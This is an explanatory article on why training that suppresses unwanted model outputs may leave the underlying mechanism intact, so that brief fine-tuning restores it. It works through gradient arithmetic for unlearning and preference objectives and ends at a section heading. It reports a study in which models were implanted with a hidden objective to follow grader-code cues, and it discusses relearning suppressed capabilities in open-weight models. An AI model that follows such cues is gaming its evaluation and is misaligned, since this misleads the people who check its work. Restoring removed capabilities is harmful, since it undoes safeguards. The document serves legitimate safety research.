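# Vanishing training signal after an unwanted output has been suppressed

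## The training signal, and the argument that it disappears

When developers train a neural network to stop producing some output, the training changes the network's weights only to the extent that the training objective still responds to that output. As the output becomes rare, this training signal weakens, and so does the pressure to change the internal machinery that produces the output. Some researchers therefore suspect that much training against unwanted behaviour suppresses the behaviour but leaves most of the machinery in place, where a little further training can reconnect it. This possibility matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. It also matters for machine unlearning, which aims to remove specified knowledge or capabilities from a trained model.

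### Loss, logit and gradient

A language model is a function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials.

A harmless example can stand in for a dangerous question. Given the text "The capital of France is", a model continues with "Paris", but a developer wants it to continue with "unknown". "Paris" is the unwanted output, and the mechanism is the set of weights and internal computations that produce it when nothing blocks them.

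The developer first needs a number that measures how far the model is from the wanted behaviour. This number is the loss. A common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the wanted answer: about 3.0 when "unknown" has a probability of 5 per cent, and close to zero when its probability is close to one. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry records how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly while the others stayed fixed. Fine-tuning means further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. In one fine-tuning step the computer runs the model on some examples, works out the loss and its gradient, and moves every weight a short way against its entry:

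new weight = old weight − η × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss, w the weight, and η (the learning rate) sets the length of the step.

No weight touches the loss directly. A weight changes the logits, and the logits change the loss, so the chain rule of calculus splits each entry of the gradient into a product. For a single logit z,

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂z × ∂z/∂w.

With many logits and many examples, the entry is a sum of such products. The first factor in each product measures how much the loss changes with the output, and the second measures how much the output changes with the weight. If either factor is zero, that product adds nothing to the update, however large the other factor is. The training signal on a mechanism is the gradient of the loss with respect to the mechanism's weights.

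The first factor falls to zero when no error is left to correct. For cross-entropy, it equals a token's current probability minus its target probability, a result that *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) restates. The target for "Paris" is zero, so the factor is the probability that the model still gives to "Paris".

The second factor falls to zero when something between the weight and the output blocks the weight's influence. Many networks contain units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero (the ReLU function). While such a unit's input is negative, small changes to that input don't affect anything downstream. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards from the loss. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* that it can't update the weights leading into or out of a unit in this state.

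A toy model with two adjustable numbers shows both factors at work. The logit of "Paris" is z = g × k, where k is the strength of the stored association and g is a gate that lets it through. At the start, g = 1 and k = 10, the logit of "unknown" is fixed at 7, and "Paris" has a probability of about 95 per cent. The logit of "Paris" is ten times as sensitive to the gate as to the association, since ∂z/∂g = k = 10 while ∂z/∂k = g = 1. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 therefore nearly closes the gate, to 0.05, but only reduces the association to 9.90. The probability of "Paris" drops to about 0.15 per cent. At the second step, the gradient on k is some 14,000 times smaller than at the first, because it is proportional to the product of the probability, which has fallen by a factor of about 650, and the gate, which has fallen by a factor of about 21. Further training of the same kind will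 hardly weaken the association, which has lost only one per cent of its strength.

### Suppression and removal

Suppression means making the unwanted output rare on tested inputs, whatever happens inside the model. Removal means changing the mechanism behind the output so that restoring the behaviour takes about as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. The never-trained baseline is that second model, and relearning is fine-tuning that brings a suppressed behaviour back.

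Others draw the line between removal and suppression slightly differently. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in their survey *SoK*, sort unlearning methods by intention: some aim to eliminate the model's internal knowledge, while others restrict only its output and accept that the model may still encode the knowledge. They place gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse on the data to be forgotten, among the methods intended to remove knowledge, though they question whether it does so. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) instead classifies gradient-ascent methods by what they do, and counts them as behavioural suppression because their updates work on loss signals at the output.

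Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set a stricter standard by reserving the word "unlearning" for a procedure whose result is at least approximately indistinguishable from a model retrained from scratch without a precisely specified set of data (the forget set). This is the clearest definition available when such a set exists. But as they stress, a request such as "forget harmful behaviour" specifies a policy, not a set of training examples, so there is no obvious retrained model to compare against. Unlearning can still be defined in those cases by how hard the behaviour is to relearn, provided that someone can find or build a fair baseline model that was never trained on it.

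Output tests alone cannot settle which of the two has happened, partly because many different internal changes lower the same loss. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report on the work of Sondej and colleagues, gives the example of the capital of France. A model can make "Paris" less likely, and so lower the loss, by losing the fact, the meaning of "capital", or the habit of putting a noun after "is".

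The toy model makes the ambiguity exact. After its one step of training, the model gives "Paris" the same logit, and hence the same probability, as a twin whose gate is open but whose association is almost gone. We can then fine-tune each for one step, at the same learning rate, to output "Paris" again.

| | Gate g | Association k | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.00 | 10.00 | 95% |
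| After one step of suppression | 0.05 | 9.90 | 0.15% |
| The same model after one step of relearning | 1.04 | 9.91 | 96% |
| Twin with a weak association | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.15% |
| Twin after one step of relearning | 1.05 | 0.57 | 0.17% |

The relearning step reopens the gate in the first model, so the old association produces the unwanted output again. The twin has to rebuild the association first. No test of the models' outputs before that step could have told them apart.

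*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of this point. If S is a smooth score of the forbidden capability and G is the gradient of the loss used to relearn it, one small step with learning rate η changes S by roughly −η⟨∇S, G⟩. This is the learning rate times the degree to which the step points in the direction that raises S. The level of S before the step does not appear in this expression, so two released models can score equally low and still differ by a large factor in how much one step restores. Li and colleagues construct such a pair.

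Many benchmarks count a model as having forgotten when its answers no longer resemble the reference answer, but less resemblance is not always better. Yoon and colleagues observe that a model that refuses everything scores perfectly on this measure, although a model retrained without the data might still give partly correct answers.

Evidence of recovery needs as much care as evidence of forgetting. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, a study of a very small network, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) insist that a recovered detector must distinguish inputs that contain the feature from inputs that do not. A model that answers "Paris" to every question about capitals has become more likely to say "Paris" without recovering the fact. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes a test that meets this requirement. Researchers start with a set of independent facts that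 should all be gone, fine-tune the model on some of them, and check whether accuracy rises on the others. The fine-tuning never states the held-out facts, so a rise in accuracy on them suggests that the information was still in the weights.

### The argument in steps

With these terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. Apart from regularisation, training changes weights only through the gradient of the loss.
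2. The loss reacts to a mechanism only through the model's outputs on the training inputs.
3. As the unwanted output becomes rare on those inputs, that reaction tends to zero.
4. A wrapper, meaning a small learned change that blocks or redirects a mechanism's effect on the output and leaves the mechanism itself mostly unchanged, can make the output rare before training has dismantled the mechanism.

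Once the unwanted output is suppressed, the training signal vanishes, so the mechanism that produces the output survives. Relearning is fast because it only has to undo the wrapper that suppresses the output. Removing the mechanism requires a training signal that does not depend on the unwanted output still appearing.

Sondej and colleagues come closest to stating the argument in this form. They hypothesize that ordinary unlearning makes harmful circuits dormant, and that dormant circuits escape further unlearning "because backpropagation cannot locate them". They use this hypothesis to explain why it helps to train an adversarial copy of the model in which the circuits are active again.

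Some of the four steps are much better established than others. Step 1 is close to a description of gradient descent. The exception is for terms such as weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step regardless of what the model outputs. In practice, popular optimisers rescale the gradient by its recent size, so a small gradient doesn't necessarily produce an equally small step.

Step 2 holds for any loss computed from outputs alone, but "outputs" here means all of the model's outputs, not only the unwanted one. If the weights behind "Paris" also help the model complete sentences about the Louvre, and the training data includes such sentences, those weights still receive a gradient after the model stops answering "Paris" to the original question. That gradient may preserve the mechanism or weaken it. Step 2 does not apply to a loss computed from the model's internal activations,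 which is why several unlearning methods use one.

Step 3 describes saturation, the state in which an objective barely reacts to further change. Whether this happens depends on the objective. Training towards a fixed replacement answer with cross-entropy saturates, but gradient ascent on the unwanted answer does not. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) shows that the gradient at the logits does not approach zero as gradient ascent nears its goal. Even when the signal fades, it seldom reaches exactly zero, because softmax gives every token some probability. The practical question is therefore how fast the signal fades compared with how long training lasts.

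The argument depends mostly on step 4, which calculus cannot establish. The toy model has a gate because it was designed with one. Experiments would have to show whether real networks have similar gates, and whether training finds them before it erodes the mechanism. There is at least one theoretical reason to expect this in language models, which write a response token by token. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that the learning signal concentrates on the few early tokens that open a refusal, because the later tokens largely follow from them. A change confined to those early tokens would be small.

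Fast relearning also has a possible explanation that doesn't depend on the training signal fading. *Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* argues that a capability rests on structure that is spread across the weights and serves many purposes, rather than on a separate module. Truly removing the capability would then mean reorganising that structure, and there is no reason to expect that to be easy. The two explanations are compatible, but they have different implications for training. If the fading signal is the bottleneck, restoring it should allow training to remove the capability. If shared structure is the bottleneck, a strong and lasting signal will damage other abilities before it removes the unwanted one.

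### Related ideas, and the older vanishing gradient problem

The same reasoning appears in other work. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the term "gradient starvation" to safety training in which a model learns to refuse based on superficial cues, such as alarming keywords. Once the cues satisfy the objective, little signal remains for learning to judge what the user intends. This argument relies on step 3, as the suppression argument does, although here the missing signal would have built a wanted ability rather than removed an unwanted one. Liu and colleagues call their analysis of the process heuristic. *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* makes a more speculative claim that resembles step 2: if a sufficiently capable system would pursue high reward during training whatever its goals, then its goals don't affect the reward, and the gradient on them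 is zero.

The textbook "vanishing gradient problem" is a different effect, caused by depth. In a network of many layers, the factor ∂z/∂w for an early weight is a product with one term for each layer between the weight and the output. If most of the terms are smaller than one, the product shrinks exponentially with depth. The logistic function, once a standard choice of unit, has a slope of at most 0.25, so the slopes across twenty such layers multiply to at most 0.25²⁰, less than one part in a trillion. Early layers then learn almost nothing, even when the loss is high and the model's answers are wrong. Engineers largely overcame this problem with units such as ReLU, careful initial weights, and connections that let the gradient bypass layers.

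None of those remedies helps with saturation, which comes from the other factor, ∂L/∂z, and occurs because training has succeeded as measured by the loss. It can happen even in a single-layer network. Changing the objective distinguishes saturation from gradients that vanish with depth. If a saturated model is now trained to say "Paris" again, ∂L/∂z immediately grows sharply in magnitude. In the toy model it goes from about 0.0015 to nearly −1, with no change to the network. In a network whose gradients vanish with depth, the early layers still receive almost no gradient under the new objective. A closed gate or an inactive ReLU unit is an intermediate case. It cuts the path from weight to output, as depth does, but at a single point, and training itself may have caused the block.

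## How quickly the signal fades under different training objectives

The training objective determines whether the training signal tends to zero as the unwanted output becomes rare, as step 3 of the argument claims, and how fast. Both can be worked out exactly for a model with only two possible answers. Let z be the logit of the unwanted answer minus the logit of the other answer. The unwanted answer then has probability p = σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where σ is the sigmoid function, and p increases with z at a rate of p(1 − p). Training objectives differ in ∂L/∂z, the first factor of the chain rule. The second factor, ∂z/∂w, depends on the network and is the same for every objective.

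### Two answers, four objectives

Supervised fine-tuning on the other answer minimises −ln(1 − p). The slope of this loss with respect to z is p, as with "Paris" in the previous section.

Reinforcement learning needs no reference answer. The model samples an answer, a reward function scores it, and a policy gradient method raises the probability of answers that score better than average. If the unwanted answer gets a penalty of one point and the other answer gets none, the expected penalty is p, the probability of the unwanted answer, and its slope is p(1 − p). For small p, this is almost the same as the supervised signal. Near p = 1, the supervised signal is at full strength, but the policy gradient is close to zero because the model almost never samples the answer that training should reinforce.

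Gradient ascent on the unwanted answer's loss minimises ln p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. The slope with respect to the answer's logit is 1 − p, which grows towards one as p approaches zero. Relearning the answer minimises −ln p, so its slope has the same size and the opposite sign.

| p | Supervised, other answer | Policy gradient with penalty | Gradient ascent | Relearning |
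|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The entries are absolute values. Under the first two objectives, the signal that suppresses the answer is weakest where the signal that restores it is strongest. At p = 0.001, the signal on z from a relearning step is about a thousand times as large as the signal from another step of supervised suppression.

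The difference adds up over a training run. Suppose training acts directly on z in small steps, with duration measured as the number of steps times the learning rate. Supervised training needs about 10 units to reduce p from 0.5 to 0.1, another 92 to reach 0.01, and another 902 to reach 0.001. Relearning takes about 8 units to raise p from 0.001 back to 0.5. The supervised signal never reaches zero, but each further tenfold reduction in p takes about ten times as long as the last.

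This asymmetry comes from the shape of the loss and does not show what the mechanism is. A never-trained baseline that gave the answer with probability 0.001 would receive an equally strong relearning signal. If a suppressed model relearns faster than that baseline, the reason must be ∂z/∂w, which measures how much a small change in the weights moves the logit.

Real models choose among tens of thousands of tokens, so the unwanted answer can become rare before the replacement becomes likely. The cross-entropy gradient is then still strong, but most of it raises the replacement's logit, and the part that lowers the unwanted logit is only p. In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examined training on substitute answers using TOFU, a benchmark in which a model has to forget biographies of invented authors. At each step they took the dot product of the gradient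 of the unlearning objective and the gradient of the model's loss on the text to be forgotten, which estimates whether the step erases that text or restores it. The training erased the text only in the early steps, and later steps could help the model relearn it.

In all six combinations of model and forget-set size, the final score for how strongly the model encodes the targeted text was higher than before this training. In Phi-1.5, a small model trained to forget 5 per cent of the authors, the score rose from 0.56 to 0.80. A fading signal would explain why the erasure stopped but not why the score rose, so something else in the training must have caused the increase.

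The signal may also concentrate on the first few tokens of a response. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues compared a safety-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B with its base model on harmful requests. The KL divergence between the two models, a measure of how far their probability distributions differ, fell from about 1.8 at the start of the response to about 0.5 later on. This is consistent with the idea, but the comparison used finished models and did not measure the gradients during training.

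### Why gradient ascent keeps its signal and damages the model

Gradient ascent is the exception to step 3 noted earlier, because its signal at the logits does not fade. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, prove that in logistic regression on nearly orthogonal inputs, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps. Nothing in the objective stops this movement once the model no longer gives the unwanted answer.

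Language models soon break down under gradient ascent. When Zhang and colleagues used it to make Llama-2-7B-chat forget 1 per cent of the TOFU authors, forgetting peaked after the sixth gradient step and then got drastically worse. They measure forgetting by "forget quality", the p-value of a test for differences between the unlearned model and one retrained without the forget set, so a model that breaks down also scores badly. When the task was to forget 5 per cent, performance on everything else quickly dropped to zero and the model produced gibberish, which Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse.

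A persistent signal also may not change the mechanism that produces the unwanted output. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that a model can keep lowering a token's probability either by reducing its logit or by raising the logits of other tokens. The second method distorts the model's other predictions and can leave the association that produces the unwanted token unchanged. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* concludes from its review of the literature that gradient ascent starts a new trajectory rather than reversing the original training, which leaves the underlying representations largely intact. If that is right, a signal that persists at the output is not enough to remove them.

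Wang and colleagues trace the damage to a factor of 1/p. The gradient of ln p is the gradient of p divided by p, so the tokens that the model has already unlearned receive the largest multiplier. In the two-answer model this doesn't make the gradient explode, because the gradient of p contains a factor of p(1 − p), and dividing by p leaves 1 − p. The division cancels the factor of p that would otherwise make the gradient fade.

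Their remedy restores the fading by multiplying each token's term by p^α, where α is a constant, set to 5 or 7 in their tests. With α = 1, the signal in the two-answer model would be p(1 − p), the same as for policy gradient with a penalty. With α = 5, it is below 0.00001 at p = 0.1. Making the signal fade sooner reduced the damage. When Llama-2-7B was trained to forget 5 per cent of the authors, plain gradient ascent reduced its general performance score from 0.63 to zero, while the weighted version left it at 0.64. The weighted version still reduced the measure of encoded target text from 0.77 to 0.01, but the same measure on text meant to be kept also fell, from 0.83 to 0.47. None of these scores measures relearning, so they don't show how much of the mechanism survived.

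### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues propose a different remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), which also makes the signal fade. Let p_ref be the probability that the model gave to the unwanted answer before unlearning, and let r = p/p_ref. NPO minimises (2/β) ln(1 + r^β), where β is a positive constant. The gradient is the gradient of the gradient-ascent loss multiplied by a weight:

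W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start r = 1, so W = 1 and NPO behaves like gradient ascent. As the answer becomes rarer, W falls towards zero at a rate that depends on β. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. In the same logistic-regression setting, Zhang and colleagues prove that under NPO the distance between the model's weights and their starting point grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

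Suppose that p_ref is 0.5 and that training has reduced p to 0.001. The weight is then about 0.004 for β = 1, so the signal has almost disappeared, but 0.70 for β = 0.1. A small β therefore seems to prevent saturation, but only for short answers, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each of n tokens becomes ρ times as likely as before, then r^β = ρ^(nβ), so a hundred-token answer gets the same weight as a one-token answer with β a hundred times as large.

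| Change in the answer | W for β = 1 | W for β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One token, half as likely as before | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| One token, from 0.5 to 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.70 |
| 100 tokens, each 10 per cent less likely | 0.00005 | 0.52 |
| 100 tokens, each half as likely | about 10⁻³⁰ | 0.002 |

In the last row, the signal is gone even for β = 0.1, although every token still has half its original probability, which on its own would barely count as suppression. *AdaDPO* (2026) describes the same accumulation in a related training method, where small per-token differences add up over a long response until the ratio repeatedly hits its upper limit.

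Measurements on language models confirm that the weight fades within ordinary training runs. Wang and colleagues found that the average NPO weight on TOFU dropped rapidly from one to zero in a run of about 60 steps. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that most weights were close to one during the first pass through the data and declined after that. NPO therefore does most of its unlearning while it still resembles gradient ascent, and Fan, Liu and colleagues found that general performance fell most in that early phase.

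Under the formula, the weight W also depends on how well the model knew the answer at the start. For a given p, a higher p_ref means a lower W, so the training signal weakens sooner on the answers the model had memorised best. Fan and colleagues report that NPO's forget quality on strongly memorised data can drop to nearly zero.

Their results on length are harder to reconcile with a simple saturation account. Forget quality was 0.81 for the longer half of the TOFU answers and 0.58 for the shorter half, although long answers lose their weight more easily. Fan and colleagues suggest that models are worse at producing long answers before unlearning, which would make those answers easier to unlearn. But a collapsed weight shows only that the answer as a whole has become improbable, and forget quality measures only outputs. A long answer can lose its weight and score well on forget quality while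 the model's parameters have hardly changed.

Wang and colleagues repair NPO by computing the weight separately for each token, so that progress on one token no longer switches off the signal for the rest of the answer. On the 5 per cent task with Llama-2-7B, this lowered the measure of encoded target text from 0.08 to 0.02 and preserved far more of the text that the model should keep. Fan and colleagues instead drop p_ref and divide the log-probability of the answer by its length. Their version, SimNPO, raised forget quality on the 5 per cent task from 0.79 to 0.99 with almost no change in general performance. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) disputes how harmless SimNPO is. The SimNPO loss does not limit how far the model moves from the original, so the model often drifts, and in that paper's tests its general abilities suffered badly even with an extra loss to protect them. Yoon and colleagues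 classify both gradient ascent and NPO as suppression of output likelihood, not as unlearning in their strict sense.

### Preference pairs saturate with the margin

Zhang and colleagues derived NPO from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss depends on the margin m, which is how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer minus how much it has raised that of the rejected answer. In the form that Zhang and colleagues use, the loss is −(1/β) ln σ(βm), and its slope in m has size σ(−βm), which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as m grows. The probability p of the unwanted answer does not appear in the expression for the slope.

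With two answers and β = 1, a margin of 6.9 reduces the signal to 0.001. If the original model gave the unwanted answer half of the time, p has also fallen to 0.001, and the signal has faded because training has succeeded. But if the original model gave the unwanted answer with probability 0.9999, the same margin only brings p down to 0.91, so the signal has faded even though the model still gives the unwanted answer about nine times out of ten.

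When a model has more than two possible answers, the margin can grow without any change in p. For example, training might raise the preferred answer's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand by drawing only on answers other than the unwanted one, which also gives a margin of 6.9. With β = 0.1, the margin would have to reach 69 for the same degree of saturation. Most single tokens can't reach that, but a long response can with a modest change per token.

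Without a reference model, the signal again depends on the model's current behaviour. *SimPO* (2024) replaces the margin with the difference between the current log-probabilities of the two answers, each divided by its length, so the weight is largest where the model still gives the rejected answer a higher probability. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) writes this weight as a sigmoid of that difference plus a constant. For two one-token answers, with a scale of one and the constant set to zero, the sigmoid equals p, so SimPO gives the same signal as supervised training. In the example above, it would still be 0.91.

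### Reinforcement learning without variation

The result for policy gradients holds well beyond two answers. In reinforcement fine-tuning, a model samples answers to an input x and receives a reward for each. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove the following bound on the gradient of the expected reward V:

‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 L γ(x) · SD(x)^(2/3)

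L is the length of the output in tokens, and γ(x) is the greatest sensitivity of the logits to the weights, which corresponds to ∂z/∂w. SD(x) is the standard deviation of the reward over answers sampled from the model. If nearly all of these answers receive the same reward, the gradient is nearly zero, whether that reward is high or low. Razin and colleagues extend the result to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method.

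The bound guarantees that the signal fades, but the signal can fade much faster than the bound requires. With two answers and a penalty of one point, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), and the exact slope in z is its square, p(1 − p). At p = 0.001, the slope is about 0.001, while the standard deviation to the power 2/3 is about 0.1. The exponent in the theorem therefore does not give the rate at which the signal disappears.

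Razin and colleagues studied models that fail to acquire a wanted behaviour, not suppression. They tested the small language models GPT-2 and T5-base on seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, many inputs had low reward with almost no variation. Reinforcement learning changed the answers to these inputs much less than the answers to others. On the question-answering dataset NarrativeQA, the correlation between an input's initial variation and its later change in reward was 0.48 under reinforcement learning and 0.05 under supervised training.

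This result might only mean that the model never happened to sample a good answer. To rule this out, Razin and colleagues built classification tasks with so few labels that they could calculate the expected gradient exactly. Reinforcement learning still failed to raise the reward in a reasonable time on inputs with almost no variation in reward, whereas supervised training quickly reached the maximum.

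### What Adam's rescaling can and cannot repair

These experiments also bear on an objection to step 3. Most developers train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient, smoothed over recent steps, by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If every gradient becomes a thousand times smaller and stays that small, the steps eventually return to about their old length, unless the gradients are so small that a constant in Adam's denominator outweighs the estimate. A run that trains only on the unwanted answer could therefore keep changing the model long after the raw gradient had faded.

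Adam's rescaling doesn't help in ordinary training, which mixes many kinds of examples. Suppose a suppressed example contributes a gradient of 0.001 to some weight, while other examples in the batch contribute gradients of about 1. Adam divides the sum by roughly 1, so the suppressed example still supplies only a thousandth of the step. Razin and colleagues make this point about inputs with little variation in reward, and they used Adam in the experiments where such inputs made so little progress. The same problem applies to most unlearning methods, because they add a loss on the retain set. The exception would be a weight that only the suppressed example affects, since Adam rescales each weight separately.

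Adam also spreads each step differently over the network. In the toy model of the previous section, its first step with a learning rate of 0.1 would lower the gate and the association by 0.1 each, which is 10 per cent of the gate's value and 1 per cent of the association's. Plain gradient descent changed the gate by 95 per cent for the same 1 per cent loss in the association, so Adam reduces the imbalance but does not remove it.

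Other common adjustments did no better in tests by Razin and colleagues. On NarrativeQA, standard reinforcement learning reached a training reward of 0.101. Higher learning rates, more random sampling, and a bonus for varied outputs all gave lower rewards, at most 0.080. Supervised training beforehand raised the reward to 0.537, because the model then sampled answers of differing quality. A shorter supervised phase, with 40 per cent of the steps and 1 per cent of the labelled inputs, still led to 96 per cent of the reward achieved with the full phase. The models were small, and none of the rewards came from human feedback, so the size of these effects may not carry over to current systems.

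### Rare outputs in group-based training

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the reward signal depends explicitly on differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. The model samples a group of answers for each prompt. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that answer. If all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no signal from the reward.

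With groups of eight and p = 0.001, the chance that a group contains no unwanted answer is 0.999⁸, or 99.2 per cent, so almost all the computation goes into groups that cannot affect the unwanted behaviour. In a group with a single unwanted answer, that answer receives an advantage of −√7, about −2.65, and each of the other seven receives about +0.38. In the two-answer model, the gradient on z from such a group is √7/8, about 0.33, however small p is.

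The normalisation therefore turns a weak, steady signal into a strong but rare one. Averaged over all groups, the signal is about 0.0026, roughly 2.6 times the plain policy gradient at the same p, and it still shrinks in proportion to p. A developer who stops after a few hundred groups may see only two or three strong signals, or none.

When the unwanted answer is almost certain (p = 0.999), 99.2 per cent of groups contain only unwanted answers, and these groups provide no signal either.

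### Failures while the behaviour is fully expressed

In an ongoing research project, described in a 2026 technical report, researchers gave language models a hidden objective and then compared five training algorithms for removing it. They used three models with 3 to 20 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Each question came with a cue that pointed to an answer: a snippet of grading code, a piece of metadata, or the opinion of a made-up authority. After supervised training on such questions, the models followed the cue in 98.5 to 100 per cent of cases. The researchers then trained them on the same kind of question with the correct answers.

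| Clean-up method | Mean reduction in cue-following | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83% | 63–95% |
| Self-distillation fine-tuning | 16% | 0–70% |
| GRPO and PPO | 13% | 0–98% |
| DPO | 9% | 0–69% |

The two-answer model predicts much of this ranking. When p is close to one, supervised training has its full signal, while policy gradient has almost none. In the logs of every failed GRPO or PPO run, all sampled answers followed the cue, so all advantages were zero. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, had inconsistent effects. It never helped against the grading-code cue. Against the metadata cue, with groups of eight and a temperature of 1.5, GRPO reduced cue-following by 100 per cent and PPO by 96.6 per cent, but with groups of sixteen neither method reduced it. Qwen3-4B never produced a different answer in 30 groups of eight,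 even at a temperature of 2. Results also varied widely between random seeds. On Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO reduced following of the grading code by 82 and 77 per cent with two seeds and not at all with a third.

As the margin formula allows, DPO's loss fell while the models continued to follow the cue. In 35 of 36 combinations of β, training length and task, DPO did not reduce cue-following at all. These failures show that the training signal can vanish when models always produce the unwanted output, as well as when they rarely do. They are not cases of a suppressed mechanism escaping further training, because the behaviour was never suppressed.

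The success of supervised training should be interpreted more cautiously because the cues were simple and the clean-up data matched the implanting data exactly except for the labels. The researchers concede that this setup favours supervised training, and a developer who didn't know what had been implanted could not recreate it. Wang and colleagues found supervised training on substitute answers the least effective of their methods, though they were trying to erase memorised text rather than a rule for choosing answers.

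The report also gives the mean reduction from supervised training as 83 per cent in one place and 84 in another, and its figure of 1 per cent for DPO excludes the only condition in which DPO worked. In the later stage of the experiment, models cleaned up with supervised training still followed the cue in about 47 per cent of held-out cases, well above what a reduction of 83 per cent would suggest. The 20-billion-parameter model had followed the cues in 88.5 to 98 per cent of cases before anything was implanted.

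In a control experiment, supervised clean-up reduced cue-following to between 26 and 34 per cent, compared with 33 to 44 per cent in models without the implant. The researchers regard this as erasure, but they compared the models' outputs and did not measure how much training would restore the behaviour.

Harmless further training generally did not bring the suppressed cue-following back, contrary to the researchers' hypothesis. After supervised clean-up, more supervised training on ordinary questions lowered cue-following from 47 to 33 per cent. GRPO lowered it from about 41 to 30 per cent, and DPO raised it slightly, from 47 to 52 per cent. These results count against the idea that suppressed behaviour returns under any kind of fine-tuning, but they don't test relearning, because none of this training rewarded the models for following the cue.

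The one clear exception was DPO's only substantial success, which had reduced the largest model's use of metadata from 99 to 31 per cent. Further DPO on ordinary questions raised it back to 90.5 per cent. This would happen if the first round of training had suppressed the behaviour without removing it and the second had undone the suppression, but this is a single condition in an unfinished study.

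## Why a small wrapper can end training before the mechanism changes

A fading signal preserves a mechanism only if the mechanism is still mostly intact when the signal fades. While the unwanted answer is common, supervised training on a replacement answer runs at nearly full strength. If that training mostly changes the mechanism, it will have dismantled it by the time the signal fades. Step 4 assumes that training mostly changes a wrapper instead. Step 3 doesn't guarantee this, because it concerns ∂L/∂z, which is the same for every weight. The gradients for the wrapper and the mechanism differ in the other factor, ∂z/∂w.

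### A model with three weights

A model with only three weights shows when a wrapper protects a mechanism and when it doesn't. The model is an illustration, and its figures come from simple arithmetic, not from a published study. Let the logit of the unwanted answer, relative to the only other answer, be

z = uw − kb

The weights u and w form the mechanism, and their product is its contribution to the logit. The weight b is the wrapper, and the fixed number k sets how strongly it acts on the output. At the start, u = w = 2 and b = 0, so z = 4 and the unwanted answer has probability p = 0.98. Training minimises the supervised loss −ln(1 − p), whose slope in z is p, by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The chain rule then gives

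du/dt = −pw, dw/dt = −pu, db/dt = pk

All three rates contain the same factor p, which cancels when we compare them with one another. The result is

u = w = 2e^(−b/k)

The fading signal therefore slows the updates to all three weights by the same factor, without changing the path they follow. How much of the mechanism remains depends on k and on how far b has to rise before the output becomes rare.

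| k | Wrapper's share of the initial fall in z | Share of uw left when p reaches 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 33% | 8% |
| 3 | 53% | 28% |
| 5 | 76% | 58% |
| 10 | 93% | 85% |

Training lowers z through the mechanism at a rate of p(u² + w²), which is 8p at first, and through the wrapper at a rate of pk². k is squared because it determines both how fast b moves and how much each movement changes the output.

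With k = 5, the mechanism still has more than half its original strength when p reaches 0.01. Halving u and w once more would take about 200 million times as long as all the training up to that point, because p would have to fall to about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. With k = 1, the mechanism is almost gone when p reaches 0.01, although the signal on the logit is just as weak. Step 3 holds in both cases, but step 4 holds only when the wrapper is more responsive than the mechanism.

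A wrapper can also be responsive because it contains many weights that each have a small effect. Suppose that 25 weights replace b, each acting on the output with k = 1. Each rises by only 0.28 before p reaches 0.01, but their effects add up, and the mechanism again keeps 58 per cent of its contribution. Similarly, a mechanism with many weights that all affect the output may be more responsive than the wrapper, in which case training will reduce the mechanism's contribution first.

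Unlike the gate in the earlier toy model, this wrapper leaves the path from the mechanism to the output open, so only the fall in p protects u and w. The example also doesn't explain fast relearning, because a wrapper weight that moves the logit this easily could restore the answer even in a model with no mechanism. With k = 5, such a model would need only about 20 per cent longer to get from p = 0.01 back to p = 0.5.

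### Wrappers in small trained networks

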